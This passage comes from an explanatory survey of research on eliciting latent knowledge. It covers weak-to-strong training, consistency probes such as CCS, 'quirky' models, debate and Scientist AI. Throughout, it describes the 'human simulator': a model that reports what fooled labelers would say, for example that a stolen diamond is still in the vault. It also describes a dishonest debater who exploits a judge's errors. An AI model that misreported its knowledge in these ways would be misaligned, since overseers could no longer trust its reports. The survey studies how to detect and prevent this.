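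The intended combination wins by 1,000 bits if agreement saves the last combination few bits. The savings are plausibly small if the careful process usually confirms the simple one, because their agreement is then unsurprising. But if agreement saved 1,200 bits, the last combination could need as few as N + 800 bits and win. Christiano acknowledged that several of the assumptions could easily fail.

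Evan Hubinger then worked on the proposal with Christiano, and in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* he described a series of problems with it. One, bit-splitting, is that the saving depends on leaving the facts about people until the second stage, but the learning method may add a penalty for dividing the model there. Hubinger thought an architecture whose two parts could grow freely, with a penalty proportional to their size, might solve this.

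The composition problem is harder. A rival model can use the agreement condition for another purpose, such as requiring its picture of the world to be free of contradictions. A translator can impose that requirement too, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose requiring freedom from contradictions saves 6,000 bits and already settles part of how people use language, so that agreement with the translator saves only another 7,000. The translator model then takes N + 11,000 − 13,000 = N − 2,000 bits. A simulator that requires only freedom from contradictions takes N + 1,000 − 6,000 = N − 5,000 bits, so it is shorter and therefore favored.

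Hubinger thought another version of this attack was probably the most damaging to the original proposal. Because the condition applies to the training data, a rival can require its world model to predict one part of each training input from another. This could determine so much of the world model, including language, that agreement between the heads would save almost nothing more.

An obvious repair is to require the heads to agree on all possible inputs instead of only on the training data. But people can't answer every possible question, so the model needs a test for which questions a person *should* be able to understand. If the test is whether the modeled person *does* understand, the model can include a person who understands nothing, and the heads never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it seemed basically fatal to the repaired version. The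 model could also make people simpler in ways that the training data doesn't reveal. For example, if its people never choose to live for a million years, it doesn't have to describe what they would say if they did.

Hubinger suggested limiting the agreement test to basic facts that developers can define without a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues later considered a related use of consistency. If the predictor describes the world in terms of quarks, people might say only that a diamond is a rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. Developers would then search for an arrangement that fits everything else people know about diamonds. But they would still need a way to exclude the human simulator from the search, since it also fits everything people know.

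### Estimating how reliable each labeler is

Statisticians have a more established way to deal with unreliable answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for medical records in which clinicians disagreed and nobody knew the correct entry. Their method treats the correct entry as a hidden variable and estimates it together with each clinician's error rates.

The calculation can start from a majority vote. It compares each labeler with the provisional answers to estimate how often that labeler is right. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to reliable labelers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose the two possible answers are equally likely to begin with, one labeler is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first says "yes" and the others say "no", the odds in favor of "yes" are

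(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² ≈ 8.4

The probability of "yes" is then about 89%, even though "no" won the vote. Later methods also estimate how difficult each question is, or train a classifier while estimating the labelers' reliability.

The basic method assumes that, once we know the true answer, one labeler's mistake tells us nothing about whether another will make one. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

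0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three labelers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one labeler. The Dawid and Skene method doesn't improve on this, and it also becomes almost certain of the false answers, because the explanation that best fits three labelers who always agree is that all of them are perfect.

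Developers can allow for correlated errors if some labelers disagree or if the correct answers to some questions are known. Otherwise, they can't tell whether labelers agree because they share a misconception or because they are right. Even when labelers err independently, users of the method have to assume that people are usually right. Without that assumption, on yes-or-no questions, the data would fit equally well if every "true" were "false" and every labeler thought to be right 80% of the time were right only 20% of the time.

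### Human statements as evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and colleagues are developing Scientist AI, a proposal that treats most human writing as evidence about a hidden truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, an automated process presents direct measurements, results of running code and proven statements as plain facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it.

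*The Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The second statement can be true even if Newton had no apple. The Scientist AI system can therefore learn from his claim without accepting it.

During training, a component called the Explainer generates unobserved statements that might account for each record, and the predictor estimates their probabilities. If somebody claimed x, the Explainer must generate the statement "x is true", and it might also generate "the speaker intended to deceive". The estimates are meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a starting distribution and all the records. Users can then ask whether x is true instead of what a person would say about it.

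Suppose the system in the SmartVault starts out 99.9% confident that the diamond is in place. Three people watch the footage and write that it is there, which doesn't change the probability, because they would write the same if a screen had fooled them. A scale under the pedestal then reads zero, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening when the diamond is there and a 90% chance when it isn't. The probability that the diamond is in place falls to about 10%, but a human simulator that predicts the three people's labels would still answer that it is there.

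This is a clear advantage over a vote among labelers, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a plain fact. Bengio and colleagues include "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are well supported, but sorting a whole training corpus also means classifying less certain claims. If the sorting process regularly records a popular misconception as a fact, the system receives a systematically wrong label. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and they suggest checking for suspicious data and having the system withhold answers when it is unsure. They list requirements for the sorting process but don't provide a finished algorithm.

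### What would fix the meaning of "true"

For most claims x, the data doesn't contain the correct value of the variable "x is true". Something else has to ensure that this variable represents whether x is true and not, say, whether well-informed people would assert x. The two have the same value on every question that such people get right.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a statement's meaning comes from its place among many others. "The diamond is in the vault" has paraphrases and translations, contradicts "the vault is empty", and has consequences for what a scale or camera will record. A single variable for the diamond's location can explain all of these. A variable with a different meaning might explain some of them but would need extra complications to explain the rest. Beliefs also usually result from facts, so a model that includes the facts should predict what people say better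 than one that treats their statements as having no cause.

The argument is strongest when many measurements don't depend on human opinion. It is weaker for people's intentions, which nobody can observe directly, and for thefts that falsify the instrument readings as well as fooling people. A good model of the world will also contain both the diamond's location and people's beliefs about it. Even if the model needs a variable for the location, the words "the diamond is in the vault" might refer to people's beliefs instead. The choice between a translator and a human simulator therefore remains, as a choice between these two meanings.

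A preference for short explanations could favor either the correct meaning of "true" or "what informed people would say". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, argues that theories containing hidden goals will be improbable because instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer. The same preference would count against the correct meaning of "true" if that meaning took more bits to specify than the other.

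*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which different models must share a hidden variable. Suppose Alice and Bob have models that agree about the observable data but may explain it with different hidden variables. Each person's variable must account for all the dependence between the observations. Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, only if it also meets a redundancy condition, which roughly means that separate parts of the data each carry the information in her variable. The result holds approximately when the conditions on the hidden variables do.

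An ordinary diamond might meet the redundancy condition, since a camera, a scale and a visitor can each detect it. If so, a translation from the AI's concepts to human ones exists. A theft that leaves hardly any trace lacks this redundancy, and a superhuman predictor may predict different observations than people do. Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find it.

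In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he had arguments that the meanings of hidden variables wouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out that they would. He suggested testing whether the system uses these variables as an ordinary language model would. Bengio and colleagues also propose comparing a system's answers to "x" with its answers to "somebody said x", and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests could expose a badly confused system. But a system that took "true" to mean "what informed people would say" might pass them, unless they included questions that informed people get wrong and the testers know the answers to.

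Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Their theorems don't fit it exactly, because they concern an evaluator who scores answers, and nobody scores most of Scientist AI's hidden variables. The theorems also assume that the developers and the model use the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, which is in doubt here. Still, if two meanings predict all the records equally well, the records can't determine which one the system learns. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and describe their assumptions about meaning as premises to test in a working system.

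### Debate with a judge who makes systematic errors

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on debate requires honest debaters to win reliably, and whether they do depends on the mistakes judges make.

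As with labels, a judge's random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones. If a judge always trusts clean footage, the debater who says that the diamond is safe wins every debate about the thief's screen. Debate can still improve on ordinary labeling, because the honest debater can explain how the screen works. How well it works depends on which mistakes the judge still makes after hearing the best arguments from both sides.

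Even a small number of these can matter if a debater can choose what to argue about. Suppose an honest argument has 200 steps, and the judge wrongly rejects a given correct step 1% of the time, however well the honest side defends it. If these errors are independent across steps, the chance that the argument contains at least one such step is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A dishonest opponent who can predict the judge's errors will challenge a step the judge would misjudge, and win. If the judge examined one step at random, the chance of a wrong rejection would fall to 1%, but a false argument with only one bad step would escape detection at least 199 times in 200. An honest debater could look for an argument that avoids the steps the judge would misjudge, but it would also have to predict the judge's errors.

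## Experiments with strong models trained by weaker labelers

To test whether a model copies its labelers' mistakes, researchers need questions that the labelers get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. Such questions are scarce when the labelers are human experts, so most experiments replace them with a small model. In weak-to-strong training, the small model labels the data, a larger model trains on those labels, and researchers score the larger model against the correct answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

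### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. This model, the supervisor, then labels new examples and makes some mistakes. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on these labels without seeing the correct ones. The researchers also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and use its score as a ceiling.

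Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

It is 0% if the student does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as the ceiling. In an image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. It scored 63.7% after training on correct labels and 60.7% after training on AlexNet's:

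(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58%

With a stronger version of DINO, the student's score rose to 64.2%, but the ceiling rose to 74.9%, so the share of the gap it recovered fell to about 42%. A stronger student can therefore be more accurate while leaving more of its ability unused.

### Results by task

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.

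On chess puzzles, which ask for the best move, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap. When student and supervisor were closer in size, students could recover over 40% of it. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain, in which each model labeled data for a somewhat larger one. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. In early tests on the language questions, the chain helped only slightly.

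Students did worst at reward modeling, which means predicting which of two responses a person would prefer. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" label in this task is the choice a person made, so recovering the whole gap would show that a student predicts human raters very well, but not that the raters made good choices.

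### Copied errors

A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than this, so the students must have copied some errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student agrees with it on 800, repeating 660 of its correct answers and 140 of its 300 errors. The student is also right on the 160 questions where it disagrees with a wrong answer, so it gets 820 right in total, which is 12 percentage points better than its supervisor.

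Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, because larger models have more capacity to learn errors and the students were trained without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

To reduce copying further, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. When the student leans toward "no" on a question labeled "yes", the ordinary loss pushes it toward "yes" and the added term pushes it toward "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth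 more often than they matched the supervisor's answers. With smaller students, the added term made results slightly worse.

The confidence term strengthens whatever the student was already inclined to answer, so it helps only if those inclinations are more accurate than the labels, as they were on most of these benchmarks. If a language model leaned toward a popular misconception that its labelers shared, the term would strengthen the misconception.

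### Errors that the student can predict

Burns and colleagues also changed which examples the supervisor got wrong while keeping its error rate the same. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers perfectly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels, as one would expect, since random errors are harder to learn than systematic ones.

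In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to every question and asked what the student thought, so the student could match the label by repeating one word. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from around 80% to under 5% with it.

This test may be a better guide to what happens with human labelers than the main experiments are. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from human writing, but the students in these experiments were not pretrained to predict what small models say. Human errors may therefore be much easier to copy than the small models' errors were. If so, the main results are too optimistic, and larger students might copy more human errors instead of fewer.

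Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of which errors a student inherits. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the simplest case, where the student finds the closest fit to the labels that its features allow, it inherits all of the first part and none of the second:

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + part of the supervisor's error it can represent

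All the errors here are average squared errors. In Li and Cai's example, a student whose supervisor has an error of 5 ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. This could happen if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error is the sum of two separate components, 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that can represent only the larger has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

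A less accurate labeler can therefore be the better choice if the student cannot learn that labeler's mistakes. In a simulation, Li and Cai ranked labelers by accuracy and by usefulness to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the labelers' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot determine which supervisor to use from unlabeled data alone. They describe two possible worlds with the same inputs, the same supervisor labels and the same trained students. Training on one supervisor's labels gives a student that is worse than the supervisor in one world and better in the other. Developers need at least some correct labels to tell which world they are in. The proofs cover only simple students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data. If the account extends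 to large networks, it is a problem for human supervision, because a model that understands people well can represent many of their errors.

Evidence from real language models comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks using the confidence term. Before training, they measured how much more often each supervisor and student agreed than their accuracies alone would predict:

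similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For instance, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them if their errors are unrelated. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

Students improved less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy seem to explain much of this, because the correlation was only −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. On average, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% afterward, while their supervisors scored 79.2%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the weak-to-strong student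 was right 71.9% of the time. Since each question had two possible answers, it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%.

The similarity that matters for human supervision is between a model's mistakes and people's, which Goel and colleagues did not measure. Among 130 language models, they found that more capable models made mistakes more similar to one another's. They also mention earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made more humanlike mistakes. If the same is true of language models, strong students may have less to gain from human labels than these experiments suggest. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to its supervisor without also changing its abilities.

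### How much the student trains

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often found that the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had trained on every example once. Memorizing individual examples could not explain the drop, because each example was new to the student. They concluded that the student was learning the supervisor's errors.

Using correct answers to choose when to stop training raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language questions. Developers who have only the supervisor's labels cannot do this. They can stop when the student best matches labels held back from training, but on the language questions this gained only about 5 of the 15 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's accuracy and calibration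 that depend on the supervisor's, and similarly recommends against training for too long on weak labels.

A shortage of labels can protect the student much as a shortage of training time can. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear teacher and a linear student with the same features and the same training rule. The student trains until it fits every label perfectly. If there are at least as many labels as features (for example, 1,000 of each), the labels determine every coefficient, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

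With only 600 labels, the student loses part of what the teacher learned, because its training rule picks the smallest set of coefficients that fits the labels. The student beats the teacher if what it loses is mostly noise, and does worse if it loses too much that was correct. If the data varies equally in every direction, the student keeps the same proportion of the noise as of the signal, so it cannot beat the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi work out the range of label counts for which the student does better than the teacher when some directions vary much more than others.

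Zeinalpour and Najafi also consider a student with its own, larger set of features. More labels can help this student if it is limited by the number of features, but can hurt if it is limited by the number of labels. For evidence from real language models, they point to a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues of distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was a much larger model.

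Developers usually collect as many human labels as they can afford. By the earlier calculation in bits, more labels favor the human simulator if the rate of predictable errors stays the same. The linear models do not indicate how many labels would be too many for a large network.

Developers can also limit the student with regularization, which means penalizing complicated or extreme solutions. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze this for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. In their model, the best penalty for the teacher is

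best penalty = noise variance × (number of features / number of labeled examples)

With 500 features, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.5. A teacher with a penalty of 0.1 fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the student has more examples than features, any small enough penalty works. If it has fewer, the penalty must fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. A penalty of 0.8 keeps the teacher from fitting real patterns as well as noise, and Moniri and Hassani prove that no student using ordinary ridge regression can beat such a teacher.

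Human labelers can make both kinds of mistake. They may read too much into accidental details, and a regularized student could correct some of those errors. But labelers who cannot see a theft behind a screen are more like the teacher with too large a penalty, because their labels are the same whether or not the theft happens. A student trained on those labels can report the theft only if it learns about it from another source.

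### What the student has already learned

The obvious source of that knowledge is pretraining. Moniri and Hassani analyze a task with an easy part, which is specific to the task, and a hard part, which many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student is a two-layer network that learned the hard part during pretraining. They prove that after one step of training on the teacher's labels, the student can learn the easy part while keeping the hard one. This is close to what developers hope will happen with human labelers, who would indicate the task while the model used its own knowledge to give answers they could not. But the result covers a very simple network and a single training step, so it leaves open whether the student would keep its knowledge through long training on people's mistakes.

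Burns and colleagues found some support for this idea in their experiments on reward modeling. Before giving the student any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset, including responses that people had disliked. This extra training made the subject more familiar to the student and raised the share of the gap it recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same training. When they also stopped training at the best point, the student recovered about 30% to 40% of the gap.

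Their students may also have had unusually easy access to the right answers. People have written a great deal about the subjects of the language questions, so the pretraining data probably included correct answers to similar ones. A superhuman model might learn things that nobody has written down, and those could be harder to elicit. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring, because DINO was pretrained without image labels and its classifier still outperformed the supervisor. However, the categories were ordinary kinds of object that people can recognize.

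### Keeping the labels that are probably right

Another approach is to discard bad labels before training the student. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) has since reported much better results with a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers train this network on a dataset with known answers, apply it to other datasets, and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

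When the supervisor answered about 53% of multiple-choice questions correctly, 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. In five of eight model pairs, the students trained on filtered labels did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and in one pair they did better. The following table gives results for OLMo2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter student whose supervisor scored 43.1%. The last column applies OpenAI's measure to the same scores.

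| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement over the untrained student | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Supervisor's labels, filtered | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovery relative to the untrained student, which makes the filter's contribution clear. On OpenAI's measure, the student recovers 81% of the gap before training on any labels, because it is a better model than its supervisor. A high score on that measure therefore does not always mean that the training achieved much.

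The filter worked less well in some other tests. On chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B improved only 76% as much with the filter as it did with correct labels. A filter trained on one type of task, such as multiple-choice questions, was also less reliable on another, such as chess.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Their filter reads the labeler's internal activations, which human labelers don't provide. Developers could try other signs of reliability, such as how long a labeler took or how much the labeler knows about the subject, but a viewer whom a thief has completely fooled may show no sign of doubt. The filter also needs training data with known answers, which developers don't have for questions that no person can answer.

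Filtering also changes which questions the student trains on. In chess, the filter tended to keep easier puzzles. Burns and colleagues had found that training only on easy puzzles improved students' performance overall, but not on the hardest puzzles. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on easy cases, so even with a perfect filter, the student's inductive bias would determine which one it learns.

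### Why a better score is not a report of what the model knows

A student can beat its labelers simply by being more consistent than they are. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes from the vault and get 850 right. They make careless slips at random in 100 scenes, and in the other 50 they miss thefts that even a careful viewer would miss. A human simulator trained on many such labels learns what a careful viewer would say, so it gets 950 scenes right. If the ceiling is 1,000, it has recovered 100 of the 150 scenes the labelers got wrong, or 67% of the gap, which is more than most students in the OpenAI experiments recovered without the confidence term. It still misses all 50 thefts.

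Some of a student's improvement can also come from its supervisor. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got right but that the student's model got wrong even after training on correct labels. The weak-to-strong student answered 42.2% of these correctly, probably because it had learned something from the supervisor's labels rather than because it was reporting what it already knew.

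Burns and colleagues found more direct evidence that students sometimes answer incorrectly even when their internal activations contain enough information to answer correctly. After training students on weak labels, they used correct labels to fit a simple classifier, known as a probe, to the students' activations. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the students.

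## Telling a model's own view apart from its model of the labeler

Developers could not fit a probe like OpenAI's to scenes that no person can judge, because they would have no correct labels. Even if the model's activations encode the right answer, developers would have to find it among everything else encoded there. A language model trained on human writing probably encodes a good deal about what people believe, so developers would need some way to tell the right answer from somebody's opinion.

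### Searching for consistent answers

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, their lead author proposed recognizing truth by its logical structure. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which starts with yes-or-no questions that have no labels. For each question, the researchers write two texts that differ only in their last word, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but CCS does not use information about which is which.

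The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, which removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. Finally, they train a probe that converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. If it gives p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, its loss on that question is

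(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would also make this term zero, so the other term penalizes low confidence and gives that probe a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 90% to "Yes" and 20% to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 100% and 0% has a loss of zero. Swapping truth and falsehood doesn't change the loss, so somebody has to decide whether a high probability means "true" or "false". For simplicity, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate.

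Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that CCS resists misleading prompts, because most of the models were unaffected, and starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unusual format, rather than the false answers, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

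A labeler's opinion satisfies the CCS loss as well as the truth does. In the vault example, a viewer who has watched the thief's screen gives 99.9% to "the diamond is there" and 0.1% to "the diamond is gone". These add up to 1, so the loss is just the square of the smaller probability, 0.001², or one millionth. The predictor gives the same statements 1% and 99%, for a loss of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. Both losses are tiny, but the viewer's mistaken opinion has the lower one because the viewer is more certain. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would not change this, because a careful viewer's opinion obeys them too.

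### The opinion of a character in the prompt

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is much more general. For any division of the questions into two groups, even a random one, a probe has zero loss if it gives 100% to "Yes" and 0% to "No" in one group and the reverse in the other. The loss therefore does not pick out truth, so the result depends on inductive bias, and in practice on which feature stands out most in the activations. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe could represent it.

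One experiment tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing positive or negative movie reviews. The experiment ran CCS 50 times on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the probe's random starting point. Many of the probes perfectly identified which word the prompt ended with, but accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

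Another version of the prompt described a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. This suggests that the probes tracked Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end of the prompt.

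That explanation fits less well with an experiment in which Alice never gives her opinion of the text in question. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic. She sorts them correctly except when the topic is a company, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they remained accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic even for companies.

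One of these simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It ignores consistency, yet its predictions were similar to those of CCS. Both methods' predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on the pairing of statements, with the consistency loss contributing little.

Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same difficulty. Features that represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is fairly consistent. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so developers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be many. Neither paper includes a count, but a model that predicts its labelers well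 must have at least one that represents what they believe.

### Models with two sets of answers

Developers may do better if they know of some situations where the model's answers are reliable. To test this, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The correct answer to 12 + 34 is 46, so Alice rejects "12 + 34 = 56" and Bob accepts it.

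They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Human labels on easy scenes are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. In Bob's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output differ, so the probe's scores show which one it has learned.

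Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 75% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. When the questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%. The probes worked most reliably in the models' middle layers, before the final layers prepare the output.

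The model represented the correct answer even when it didn't need it to apply Bob's rule. For addition, a model has to work out the real sum to apply the rule. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never", which a model could do without understanding either sentence. The best method still closed 86% of the gap on this dataset, compared with 81% on addition.

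These probes depended on the researchers knowing that Alice's easy answers were correct. CCS closed 54% of the gap when they trained it on those same questions. It closed only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, with Alice's and Bob's prompts mixed together, even though they used correct labels to decide which end of its scale meant "true". This second setup is close to the position of developers who do not know when a model's answers are reliable.

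Quirky models are also a favorable test, because the fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also rewarded them for answering correctly as Alice. Training a model only on labelers' answers wouldn't reward it for keeping track of the truth where those answers are wrong. ARC assumes that the predictor will represent the truth anyway, because it needs the truth to forecast the footage. A language model might keep what it learned in pretraining for similar reasons, but quirky models can't show whether it would.

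Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that only flags unusual examples. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across the layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far other examples differed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 and required no examples of false answers. It might work less well against a human simulator, which would use the same procedure on easy and hard scenes.

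### Labels that predict one another

A newer method uses the model's sense of which labels belong together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. A set of labels gets the score

α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

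P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to a label given the other labeled examples, and α sets how much predictability counts. If the labels all follow a rule the model recognizes, such as "true if the arithmetic is right", each is easy to predict from the rest. Labeling everything "true" would also be predictable, so the score subtracts for contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled "true".

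Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the model's most probable label given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

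The table below compares ICM with CCS and with training on each dataset's own labels. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the blog task is to tell which of two posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
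| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Blog authors | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than ordinary human labeling, in which one person labels each training example. The test labels come from a majority of four people. Five people recruited for the blog task were right only about 60% of the time. Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from randomly corrupted labels with the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to how the model already understands the task.

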